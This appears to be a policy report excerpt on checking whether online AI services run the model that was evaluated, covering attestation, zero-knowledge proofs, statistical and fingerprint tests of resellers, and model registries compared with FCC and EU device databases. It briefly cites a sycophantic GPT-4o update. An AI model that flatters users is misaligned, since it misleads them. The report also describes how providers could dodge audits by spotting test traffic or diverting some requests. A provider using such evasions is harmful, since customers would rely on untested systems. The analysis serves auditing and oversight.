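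Finally, a provider can leave parts of its product out of the signed statement or the proof. If Anthropic attested only to the weights of Claude Fable 5, customers would still not know which filters were active or whether Claude Opus 4.8 had written the reply. In Duddu and He's system, one model checks each output for private information, another rewrites it if necessary, and each model gets its own signed statement. A provider could do the same for its filters and for the rule that sends requests to another model. Web searches are harder to cover because a statement can record what a search returned but cannot show that the information was true.

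### How the forecasts have held up

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's AI evaluations. They proposed running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and confirming that the same code and weights were later in use. They expected minimal versions of this to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined and well-funded government. They thought most of the methods in their wider review needed years of research.

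The first forecast has proved correct. Schnabl and colleagues had a working prototype within a year, and by mid-2026 the hardware could protect models with hundreds of billions of weights with little loss of speed. The doubt about security remains, because the 2026 benchmarks measured only speed.

That doubt matters less to a hospital or a bank than to a government checking a rival. A company selling AI services has fewer resources than a state to attack its own chips, and it would risk lawsuits and lost customers if caught. Attestation may therefore be good enough for a registry of commercial models well before it is good enough for a treaty.

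Zero-knowledge proofs have advanced faster than some specialists expected. In April 2026, Bicakci judged that they required too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights and saw them as a medium- to long-term option. By November 2026, Solberg had proved that replies came from a model with 32 billion weights, though without hiding the weights, and Anthropic had proved replies from a model more than ten times that size. Both used open-weight models, and neither showed that a provider could afford to prove every reply from a busy commercial service.

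All of these methods require the provider to cooperate. If the provider offers neither attestations nor proofs, customers can only study the service's replies.

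## Testing an online service from the outside

Anyone who can use a service can send it prompts and compare its answers with those from the evaluated version of the model. Because a model's answers vary at random, testers repeat their questions many times and compare the two sets of answers.

### How the comparison works

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison between a service and a reference version of the model as a standard statistical problem. P is the probability that the reference version gives each possible answer to the chosen prompts, and Q is the same for the service. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, meaning that the service and the reference are equally likely to give any particular answer. The tester then calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the null hypothesis were true.

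This requires a measure of distance. Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, y and y′ are two answers from the service, k scores how similar two answers are, and E is an average. If the sources are identical, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source, and the MMD is zero. The score that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It can miss some differences entirely, but it needs fewer samples than more thorough scores.

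Suppose a tester asks each source 50 times to pick red, blue or green.

| Answer | Reference | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 20 |
| Blue | 15 | 15 |
| Green | 5 | 15 |

Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they differ, so that its average is the share of pairs that match. Two reference answers picked at random match 44.9% of the time, two answers from the service match 32.7% of the time, and a reference answer matches one from the service 36% of the time. The estimated MMD is 0.449 + 0.327 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.056.

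Chance alone could produce a gap like this. To find out how often, the tester can shuffle all 100 answers into two new groups of 50, recompute the MMD, and repeat this a thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quicker method, Pearson's chi-squared test, when answers come from a short list. If the two sources were the same, the best estimate of each one's counts would be 25 red, 15 blue and 10 green. Each source's actual counts differ from these by 5, 0 and 5, so χ² = 2 × (5²/25 + 0²/15 + 5²/10) = 7, which gives a p-value of 0.03.

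The tester has to choose a threshold in advance. This service would fail at a threshold of 5% and pass at 1%. The threshold is also the false-alarm rate, so at 5% about one honest service in twenty would fail.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. If the shares in the table were the true ones, a test with 50 answers from each source would detect the difference about 65% of the time at the 5% threshold. With 100 answers from each, it would do so more than 90% of the time. A pass after only 50 answers is therefore weak evidence that the models are the same.

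A dishonest provider can reduce the test's power by sending only some requests to another model. If it diverted 20% of requests in this example, its answers would be 56% red, 30% blue and 14% green. The tester would then need about 870 answers from each source, instead of 50, for the same 65% chance of detecting the substitution.

### Tests of Llama services and hourly monitoring

Gao and colleagues tested whether a model's outputs could reveal that it had been compressed or given a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its text. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, ten times each, and compared the results with those from the original weights. In the median case, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time. It caught almost every swap between different models, but only 75% of swaps between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

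In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from its Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

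Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways a provider might cheat. They trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Benchmarks also helped little: Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. Asking a model for its name often failed too, because a provider could use a hidden prompt to make it give a different name.

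Cai and colleagues also found the MMD test much weaker than Gao and colleagues had. It detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, the detection rate fell to about the false-alarm rate when the provider used the compressed copy for only 20% of requests. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to users could reliably catch a provider determined to hide a substitution.

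Some services return log probabilities along with text, showing how likely the model considered each of several possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and requested one token in return. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. When they asked some of the providers what had happened, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

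In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method from the same team that needs only the text a model returns. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely answer, so even a slight change to the model can make one more likely than the other.

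Monitoring of this kind compares a service's current behavior with its past behavior. It would have been suited to detecting OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. But if a provider ran the wrong model from the start and never changed it, every hourly check would pass.

### Fingerprints and resellers

Testers use behavioural fingerprints to identify which model a service is running, rather than only detect that the model has changed. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes a fingerprint as a pattern in a model's responses to specially chosen prompts. Much of the 2026 research uses fingerprints to check resellers, which pass customers' requests to other companies' models and can save money by substituting cheaper ones.

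Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these resellers with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool, which matched 11 to the wrong model. Three more resembled the right model less closely than they should have. Two resellers' "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

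Even a correct match could be misleading. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet their versions answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A hospital that relied on the fingerprint would have overestimated the accuracy of the resellers' versions.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a service runs the stated model by asking about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what that model knows. The reference model gives the same answer each time, sometimes a wrong one, and other models are less likely to give that answer. With 105 to 681 questions per model, the method caught every substitution of a cheaper or similarly priced model for the reference model (155 in total) and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. On six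 resellers' platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints failed the test, and six of those seven were listed as Claude models. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the study, cost about $0.67.

Miao and colleagues audit a service by asking only five simple multiple-choice questions, 50 times each. They tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per audit. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) likewise builds fingerprints from one-token answers to trivial prompts.

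These results come from controlled trials in which the honest service used the same settings as the reference. Real services may add their own prompts, and some tests then fail badly.

| Method | Conditions | Missed substitutions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Matched settings, Zhang and colleagues | 18.7% | 4.7% |
| LLMmap | Matched settings, Zhang and colleagues | 5% | 3% |
| MMD test | Six varied set-ups, Fang and colleagues | 0 of 60 | 29 of 30 |
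| LLMmap | Six varied set-ups, Fang and colleagues | 14 of 60 | 19 of 30 |
| KBF | Six varied set-ups, Fang and colleagues | 0 of 60 | 0 of 30 |

The MMD test caught every substitution in the varied set-ups only because it flagged almost everything. Fang and colleagues designed KBF and ran the comparison themselves, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The test by Miao and colleagues is also sensitive to settings. It flagged DeepSeek's Flash model at least 99% of the time when they gave the model an extra instruction, such as to answer in lower case, although the model had not changed.

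This sensitivity is a fault for a customer who suspects a reseller of fraud and wants a test that ignores harmless differences in prompts, but it helps a customer who wants the system that the evaluator tested and so needs to know about a new prompt too. KBF could pass a service that had kept the evaluated weights and replaced the rest of the system.

### Where the reference answers come from

If a model's weights are open, a tester can run it independently and use it as the reference. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires this, so it works only for open models. For closed models, researchers usually use the developer's official API as the reference. They can then check whether a reseller's service matches the developer's, but not whether the developer still serves the version that an evaluator tested. Only someone who collected answers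 from that version during the evaluation can check that.

Even when a service runs the right weights, comparing its answers with those from a reference copy is never exact. Cai and colleagues set models to choose the most likely token every time, which should remove the randomness. But across 100 prompts, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. Small differences in hardware and software are enough to cause this, because one different token can change the rest of an answer.

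### Providers that recognise a test

A provider could also look for test traffic, such as known benchmark questions or repeated prompts, and answer it with the genuine model while using a cheaper one for everyone else. Fifty requests to pick a colour would be easy to spot. Fang and colleagues use questions that look more ordinary, and testers can generate new ones, but the researchers do not claim security against a provider that recognises every question.

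A provider that cannot recognise tests can still send a small, random share of requests to a different model. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, two rounds of questions caught 95% of cheating services once they diverted between 15% and 34% of requests to a budget model, or between 22% and 55% to a substitute of similar quality. A provider that diverted 5% of requests would escape detection more often but save much less money.

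### Why a difference does not reveal its cause

Even a tester who knew the exact probability of every answer a service gives could not generally tell which part of the system produced those answers. Camargo (2026) proves this in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. Suppose a model gives answers with probabilities P, but a tester observes probabilities Q. The provider could have placed a rule between the model and the user that multiplies each answer's probability by Q/P, which makes the output exactly Q. A different model with probabilities Q and no such rule would produce the same output. The argument requires only that the original model has a nonzero probability of giving every answer that appears in Q.

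In the colour example, the evaluated model might pick red 60% of the time, blue 30% and green 10%. A rule that multiplies these probabilities by 2/3, 1 and 3 would change them to 40%, 30% and 30%. A substitute model could produce the same final percentages without any rule. Asking for a million more colours would measure the percentages more precisely, but would not show whether the service was using the rule or a substitute model.

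Camargo does not allege that any major provider uses such a rule, and notes that log probabilities, open weights or access to the provider's code can narrow the possibilities. A customer who wanted the evaluated system has reason to worry whichever part of the system changed, but cannot show from the answers alone that the provider swapped the model.

A match is also limited as evidence. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that a claim may concern a model's family, its exact version, the endpoint or the route of a single request, and that evidence for one does not prove the others. Two versions might also give the same answers to every question about colours and obscure facts but respond differently to a request for help with a weapon.

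### What a registry could add

The most useful addition would be stored reference answers. An evaluator with access to a version could ask it a large set of questions and keep the answers for later checks, but would have to do so before the developer changed or withdrew that version.

The evaluator should also collect answers from the configuration users will get. Answers saved from the Zero Energy runs, for example, might not match those from the public GPT-6.2 Astra even if the weights were identical. If the developer later announced a new system prompt, the evaluator would need to collect new answers.

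The registry should not publish the questions, because providers could prepare for them, but it could publish a digest of the whole set. Each check would reveal some questions to the provider, so the evaluator would need enough for many checks. In the study by Miao and colleagues, 5,000 reference answers cost between $0.06 and $0.96 for each of the four models they priced. At those prices, collecting new reference answers every week for a year would cost about $3 to $50 per model. It would be harder to write the 260 questions needed, five for each week, that distinguish models as well as the study's original five did.

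Scheduled checks are already practical. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that continuously fingerprints endpoints and publishes the results on a website. A registry could run similar checks from ordinary customer accounts at irregular times and link each result to the model version listed in the registry entry.

If a registry checked 200 honest services every week, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check, it would get about 104 false alarms a year. Repeating each failed check with new questions would reduce that to about one a year if the errors in the two checks were independent. They would not be independent if, for example, the provider had moved the same model to new hardware.

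A repeated failure would justify marking the entry "match not confirmed" and asking the provider what had changed, but not accusing it of fraud, since an updated prompt or a new chip could be responsible. Chauvin and colleagues found that providers can decline to answer outside researchers. A registry could require providers to answer in order to keep the evaluation record attached to the service, and require attestation or an inspection if the explanation left doubt about the match. Until the match was confirmed, a hospital or bank could treat the running service as untested.

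## Public lookup, confidential data and the duty to check

To use an attestation or a fingerprint, a customer first has to find the right registry entry. In the design by McKernon and colleagues, only approved government officials could access the registry itself, but the public could search a portal to learn whether a model's developer had registered it. Each model would have a unique identifier, and developers would receive a digital certificate and a logo to display in their products.

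### What users could learn from the portal

A person who wants to check a chatbot usually knows only its product name. The portal might confirm that the developer has registered a model of that name, but the person still could not tell which version the chatbot uses, because companies rarely disclose it.

A hospital buying transcription software can ask the vendor which model the software uses, search the registry for the model's identifier and require the vendor to guarantee in the contract that the model is registered. The hospital then knows that an identifiable developer has filed information with the government and can be held responsible for the model, but not whether anyone has tested the model, which version they tested or what they found.

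A model's absence from the portal is harder to interpret. The model may be unlawful, or it may fall below the threshold for registration. The public can't tell which, because the model's size and compute figures are in the closed part of the registry. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to assure large clients that a model is either registered or exempt, so clients would have to rely on the developer's word. Officials could remove the doubt by also listing models they have confirmed to be exempt.

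McKernon and colleagues compare the certificate to those that websites use. For a website, a trusted authority signs a statement that links a web address to a public key. The visitor's browser checks the signature and makes the site prove it holds the matching private key, so an impostor gains nothing by copying the certificate. But anyone can copy a logo. McKernon and colleagues say the marks must be hard to counterfeit, but do not specify how.

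The registry could link its certificate to the key that the developer's service already uses. A customer's software could then confirm that it had reached a registered developer, but not which weights were running. Website certificates have a similar limit, since fraudsters can get valid ones for addresses they own.

### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

McKernon and colleagues give several reasons for keeping filings secret. Competitors could exploit information about a model's architecture and training. Criminals might learn from test results how to misuse a model, and thieves or saboteurs could use the locations of data centres and the names of staff with access to the weights. Publishing technical details could also encourage developers to race each other and neglect safety. Finally, governments could set up a closed registry faster, because developers would resist it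 less and lawyers would have fewer disclosure questions to resolve. This last reason supports limiting public information at first, but not permanently.

The main reason to publish evaluations is to let users match them to products. Researchers also need records from many evaluators to learn which are strict. In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices and can attach restrictions to their certificates. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* explains that outsiders could not tell how often notified bodies attached restrictions because the certificates were not public, so the researchers had to ask the notified bodies.

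Secrecy can hamper evaluators too. Team-NB (2026), an association of notified bodies, objected to a European Commission proposal that would let each body see records in the EU's database only for the devices it had certified. Under this limit, a notified body could not reliably compare a device's safety problems with those of similar devices that its competitors had certified. AI evaluators would face the same difficulty if each could see only its own clients' records.

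A registry could meet most of these concerns by dividing each entry into layers.

| Who can see it | Contents |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Developer, version, evaluator, dates, risks tested, summary of the outcome, current status |
| Approved evaluators and researchers | Full test reports, apart from hazardous details |
| Government officials | Hazardous details, architecture, training data, security arrangements |

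The registry can publish an evaluator's name and the date of a test without revealing how the model works. Publishing them before the model's release might reveal that it exists, so the registry can wait until the release. The model's status could be "untested", "evaluated", "under review" or "evaluation withdrawn". The registry still needs a summary of the outcome, because the status "evaluated" doesn't show whether the evaluator was thorough or careless.

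The summary carries more risk. If it states that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, malicious users learn which model to try. The registry would have to withhold the same details for every model, because if it withheld only the alarming results, readers would soon work out what "withheld" meant.

According to *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe*, the data that manufacturers submit to have medical devices certified in Europe remain confidential. For the highest-risk devices, however, manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, and they can face legal action if it is misleading.

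### Tracing a radio device to its test laboratory

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates devices that emit radio signals, such as phones and wireless doorbells. Its order *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026) describes how certification works. A laboratory tests the device, then a certification body reviews the test report and decides whether to approve the device. If the body approves it, the FCC publishes everything in the file that is not confidential.

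A buyer starts with the FCC ID printed on the product. Digi's *How to access FCC test reports* explains that the first three to five characters identify the company that holds the approval and the rest identify the product. Entering both parts on the FCC's website brings up the approval and the test reports. Manufacturers can usually keep schematics, parts lists and circuit descriptions confidential, but not test reports.

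According to the testing company IB-Lenhardt, if a product contains a certified radio module whose own label is hidden, the outside of the product must refer to the module, for example with the words "Contains FCC ID" and the number. Software built on a registered AI model could carry a similar notice, so that a hospital would not have to ask its vendor which model the software uses.

A buyer can therefore find out who tested a radio device and read the measurements, which would not be possible with the AI portal. The records have several weaknesses, though:

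- Some equipment needs only a supplier's declaration. The FCC's *Approval Guide* does not require an FCC-recognised laboratory to test it.

- A laboratory's standing can change after it tests a device. The FCC no longer recognises 23 laboratories that it found to be under the ownership, control or direction of a foreign adversary. It acted because of those ties, which do not in themselves show that any measurement was wrong. Someone reading an old report would want to know about the change.

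- The laboratory and the certification body may have the same owner. The FCC considered barring certification bodies from reviewing tests by laboratories under common ownership, but did not adopt the rule.

- The product on sale may differ from the sample that the laboratory tested. Certification bodies have to retest some products after approval, and in 2026 the FCC ordered its staff to revise the procedures and publish significant failures.

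The last weakness resembles the gap between the AI model that was tested and the one that was released. The FCC can have someone buy a doorbell and test it, but an AI registry would need the attestations or outside tests described earlier to check an online service.

### Tracing a medical device to its certifier

EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, gives buyers less detail about tests but more about certification decisions. According to the European Commission's *Notified Bodies and Certificates module*, notified bodies must record every certificate they issue, suspend, withdraw or refuse, along with any restrictions, and the public can see this information. The Commission requires each certificate to have a unique number and be linked to exactly one notified body.

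An AI registry could usefully copy the rule on refusals. Without such a rule, a developer could approach several evaluators and publish only the most favourable report, leaving customers unaware of the others.

Use of EUDAMED became compulsory only on May 28, 2026, and the database was still incomplete that December. According to the Irish regulator's notice, *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (HPRA, 2026), companies had until November 28, 2026 to register devices already on the market, and notified bodies have until May 28, 2027 to enter older certificates. Until then, a missing certificate might mean only that nobody has entered it.

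Buyers also cannot use EUDAMED to judge how well a notified body's past decisions turned out. MedTech Europe's *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone* (2026) lists the four parts that became compulsory, and the part for reports of harm after sale is not among them. The part for market surveillance is for authorities only, according to *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025), a notice from the Austrian regulator BASG.

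Poor data entry has caused further trouble. In November 2024, OpenRegulatory's *EUDAMED* (2024) reported that the certificate search listed 442 certificates. A program checking about 500,000 device pages found another 3,843, so the search had shown only about a tenth of the total. EUDAMED stored a separate copy of a certificate for each device it covered, so it had 160,118 entries for roughly 4,000 certificates. Some copies had slightly different certificate numbers because of typing errors, such as an extra space. OpenRegulatory is a consultancy with a rival database, and its figures predate compulsory use of EUDAMED.

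Duplicate records in an AI registry would be dangerous when an evaluator withdrew a result. Suppose an evaluation covers one model version that 30 products use. If the registry stored 30 copies, staff could correct 29 and leave one product looking safely evaluated. The registry should store each evaluation once and link it to every product that uses the evaluated version.

### Making developers register and buyers check

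McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on customers to enforce registration. Anyone using a model above the threshold would have to confirm that it was registered or risk a fine. US law already makes pharmacies check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for controlled drugs, and banks have to verify their customers' identities. The duty to check models would begin 6 to 12 months after the registry opened, to give the public time to learn about it.

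The authors see little point in prosecuting everyone who uses a chatbot, and expect the duty to check to work best between businesses. If phone makers and software companies could be fined for using an unregistered model, they would demand proof of registration before signing a contract. The government would need fewer inspectors, and a developer that refused to register would lose its largest customers.

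A business could meet this duty without looking at an evaluation. Legislators could require more of buyers in high-risk fields. For example, a hospital might have to record which version it uses and whether the registry lists an evaluation of that version. The hospital could still choose a version with no listed evaluation, but it could not later claim that it didn't know.

Developers that failed to register would pay a percentage of their annual revenue or a fixed amount for each day of delay. A percentage adjusts the fine to the company's size. At 4%, the maximum under the EU's data protection law, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $800 million and one with $500,000 would pay $20,000. But a start-up could spend a billion dollars of investors' money on a frontier model before it had any revenue, and a percentage fine would then be zero. It would still have to pay a fixed daily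 fine.

The law also has to cover false filings. Under the FCC's rules, an applicant can be liable for an inaccurate written statement made without a reasonable basis, even if it did not intend to deceive. A similar rule for AI would apply to a developer that carelessly named the wrong snapshot in an evaluation record.

McKernon and colleagues want a national government agency to run the registry with little outsourcing. As warnings against outsourcing, they cite the credit-rating agencies whose ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis and failures in Boeing's certification of its own aircraft. Running the registry would also give officials technical experience. Hadfield and colleagues suggest initially placing the US registry in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security.

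The FCC uses private companies for testing and certification but keeps the public database and enforces the rules itself. This division would suit AI evaluations, since no government could test every version. It would also prevent evaluators from controlling the records customers use to judge them.

### Objections to registration

How strong the objection about cost is depends on what information the registry requires. McKernon and colleagues propose aligning national registries so that companies don't have to prepare a different filing for each country. The FCC estimated that requiring 642 laboratories and certification bodies to report where their staff work would cost them about $16,000 a year in total. It assumed that each would need an hour of a bookkeeper's time every two years. An evaluator could probably report its name and test dates just as cheaply, but tracing the origin of all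 a model's training data could cost far more.

Developers may also reasonably fear that registration will lead to licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licences, restricted access and compulsory off-switches among the policies it could later support. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundation for licensing. Legislators could address this fear by limiting the agency to checking that filings are complete and truthful, so that anything further would need a new law. They would also have to define when officials may suspend a registration, because suspension has the same effect as revoking a licence if using an unregistered model is illegal.

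Foreign developers may ignore the registry. The FCC has had trouble serving legal papers on foreign companies that broke its rules. The duty on buyers partly avoids this problem because the government can fine the domestic customer instead. Open-weight models are harder to control because people who have downloaded one can keep using it after a suspension, and its developer may have no local office or paying customers. A registry could let a company that hosts or distributes the model register it. EUDAMED offers a precedent, since it requires importers and manufacturers' representatives to register as well as manufacturers. A registry still could not prevent private users from running unregistered models at home.

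The logo could mislead people even if everyone obeyed the rules. McKernon and colleagues suggest a "stamp of approval", although their registry would not approve models. They warn elsewhere that weak safety tests can make the public believe a model is safe, and a logo that requires no test could do the same. The wording should be closer to "Registered, not approved", with a link to the public part of the entry. Some people would still ignore the explanation, so the registry should also make the status readable by software.

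### Registration compared with approval before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a much stricter system, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. It would cover any model whose planned training compute exceeded a high threshold.

1. Before training, the developer would need the regulator's permission. It would have to describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities would progress and agree to safety and security measures.

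2. During training, the regulator would set requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one.

3. After training, the developer would carry out the experiments and the regulator would verify the results.

4. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a deployment card that specified how the developer could release it and which precautions had to continue.

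Users would have a simpler rule, because any covered model lawfully on sale would have passed. But they could rely on that only if the requirements covered the important dangers and the experiments could detect them. *Certified Safe* describes both as major challenges and calls for better evaluation methods as an urgent first step. It also warns that developers might use a model internally without permission, that a compute threshold might catch harmless models, and that the process could slow American innovation.

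A regulator that relied on OpenAI's usual tests would have approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A registry entry could have listed sycophancy as "not tested", which would have been accurate and might have prompted somebody to test it.

Registration leaves more of the judgement to customers than approval does, and many customers lack the expertise to assess a model. This is a serious disadvantage when a failure could harm people who never chose to use the model, as with biological weapons. Approval is better suited to such dangers once the tests are reliable. It would still need a registry so that buyers could confirm they are using the version the regulator approved.

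### Identifiers for running AI systems

People also deal with AI systems that someone else has chosen. For example, a clinic may receive a booking request from a patient's AI assistant without knowing which model sent it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each running system carry an ID that others can inspect.

The ID would identify an instance, which is roughly one user's chat session, in the form system_identifier:instance_identifier. Every session on the same system would share the system identifier, which would change if the underlying model changed. The instance identifier would be unique to the session. The ID would also contain or link to information such as the system card, past incidents, certifications or test results. It could also include a link to the registry entry.

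The clinic's software could read the ID, look up the system identifier and find out who had evaluated that version. The software might then let the assistant book an appointment but not access medical records. If one system passed requests to another, as Claude Fable 5 does to Claude Opus 4.8, the ID could link to both.

Chan and colleagues identify three ways to attack such a scheme. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the clinic, which an encrypted connection would prevent. Someone could invent an ID and claim that a reputable company had issued it, which a digital signature would expose. Someone could also copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different system. To prevent this, the company running the system would have to bind the ID to each output, perhaps with methods already used to record the origin of images and video.

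Even then, the clinic would have to trust the company that issued the ID. Unless the company had to provide an attestation, it could dishonestly sign the identifier of an evaluated model while running a different one. The ID might also link to outdated information even if the company were honest. For example, Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original system card.

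People who run models on their own computers have no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

Because of such risks, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly where AI systems make large payments or contact people. They would let systems without IDs keep using services, perhaps with limits on how many requests they can make. IDs could also let outsiders track a person's assistant from one service to another. If the clinic wants only the evaluation record, it can avoid contributing to this tracking by using the system identifier, which is enough to find the record and is the same for every user.

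## Which registers existed in 2026 and what they let a user check

In December 2026, a hospital that wanted to check an AI model could search an official list in China or read safety reports on developers' websites. Neither would have let it trace the product it was using to an outside evaluation of the same weights. The table compares the main regimes in early December 2026, including laws whose requirements had not yet taken effect.

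| Regime | Names the exact version? | Names an outside evaluator? | Ties the record to the running model? | Can the public look it up? | Requires updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | Identifies the system, not the model inside it | Only if a notified body certified it | No | Mostly, but the rules start in December 2027 | Yes |
| EU list of models with systemic risk | Not required | No | No | Required, but apparently unpublished | Yes |
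| EU filings to the AI Office | Lists the versions covered | Usually, for the riskiest models | A digest or web address, where available | No | Yes |
| China's list of filed AI services | Model name only | No | No, apps only display a number | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified models, but no snapshot | Extent of involvement, but no name | No | On each developer's website | After a substantial modification |
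| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | No | Developers' own reports only | Much as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | New or modified models | Requires an outside audit every year | No | Developers' reports, and audit results under set rules | With each modified model, and yearly |
| US federal framework and accord | Not known | Six companies have promised to hire auditors | Not known | No | Not known |
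| Voluntary reports by institutes and developers | Rarely | Often | No | Yes, but scattered | No |

### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates many AI systems according to their use. It treats software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses creditworthiness as high-risk, and providers will have to enter such systems in a database run by the European Commission. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group, reviewed the plans and expected the database to serve mainly as a contact directory.

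The Act requires somewhat more. Under Annex VIII, as lawmakers adopted it in 2024, an entry must give the system's trade name, any other reference needed to trace it, its purpose, and whether it is on the market or the provider has recalled it. If a notified body has certified the system, the entry must also give that body's name or number and the certificate's expiry date. Providers must keep entries up to date. Anyone can read them, except those for uses such as policing and border control.

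Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants using GPT-6.2 Astra. The software would have an entry, but the Annex has no field for the general-purpose model inside it. If the company later switched to a cheaper model, the parts of the entry that an applicant could read might not change. The certificate fields would probably be empty, because most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems, such as face recognition.

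The database is also of little use yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lawmakers postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit until December 2, 2027, partly because European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follow in August 2028. Until the rules apply, a customer who finds no entry for a product can't conclude that its provider has broken the law.

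### The EU list of models with systemic risk

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The strictest duties apply to those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model is among the most capable if training it took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, so the EU covers many more models.

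The European Commission's *Article 52*, its online copy of the legal text, sets out how a model gets onto the list:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it.

2. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its classification.

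3. The Commission can also classify a model that nobody has notified, or one below the threshold that meets other criteria. In the second case, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

4. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

The Article gives no deadline for the first list, and the Commission does not appear to have published a list by early December 2026. Many models were already candidates for it. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, that had reached the threshold by June 2025.

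The Commission also gave low priority in February 2026 to the criteria for designating models, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). That may have delayed decisions about models below the threshold, but the Commission still had a duty to list the others. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

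Even a complete list would do little to help a customer match an evaluation to the model they use, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to list versions, evaluators or test results. A model gets onto the list because it is capable enough to need extra precautions, so a vendor would be wrong to advertise its listing as a mark of safety.

### What developers file with the AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office receives much more than it publishes. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, and those whose models have systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks and report incidents.

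Many developers meet these duties by following the Code of Practice. Its safety chapter requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The Office held a workshop on who should qualify and summarised it in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. These filings, together with the form that lists the versions covered and may include a digest, could contain most of what a hospital needs to match an evaluation to a model, but the hospital can't read them.

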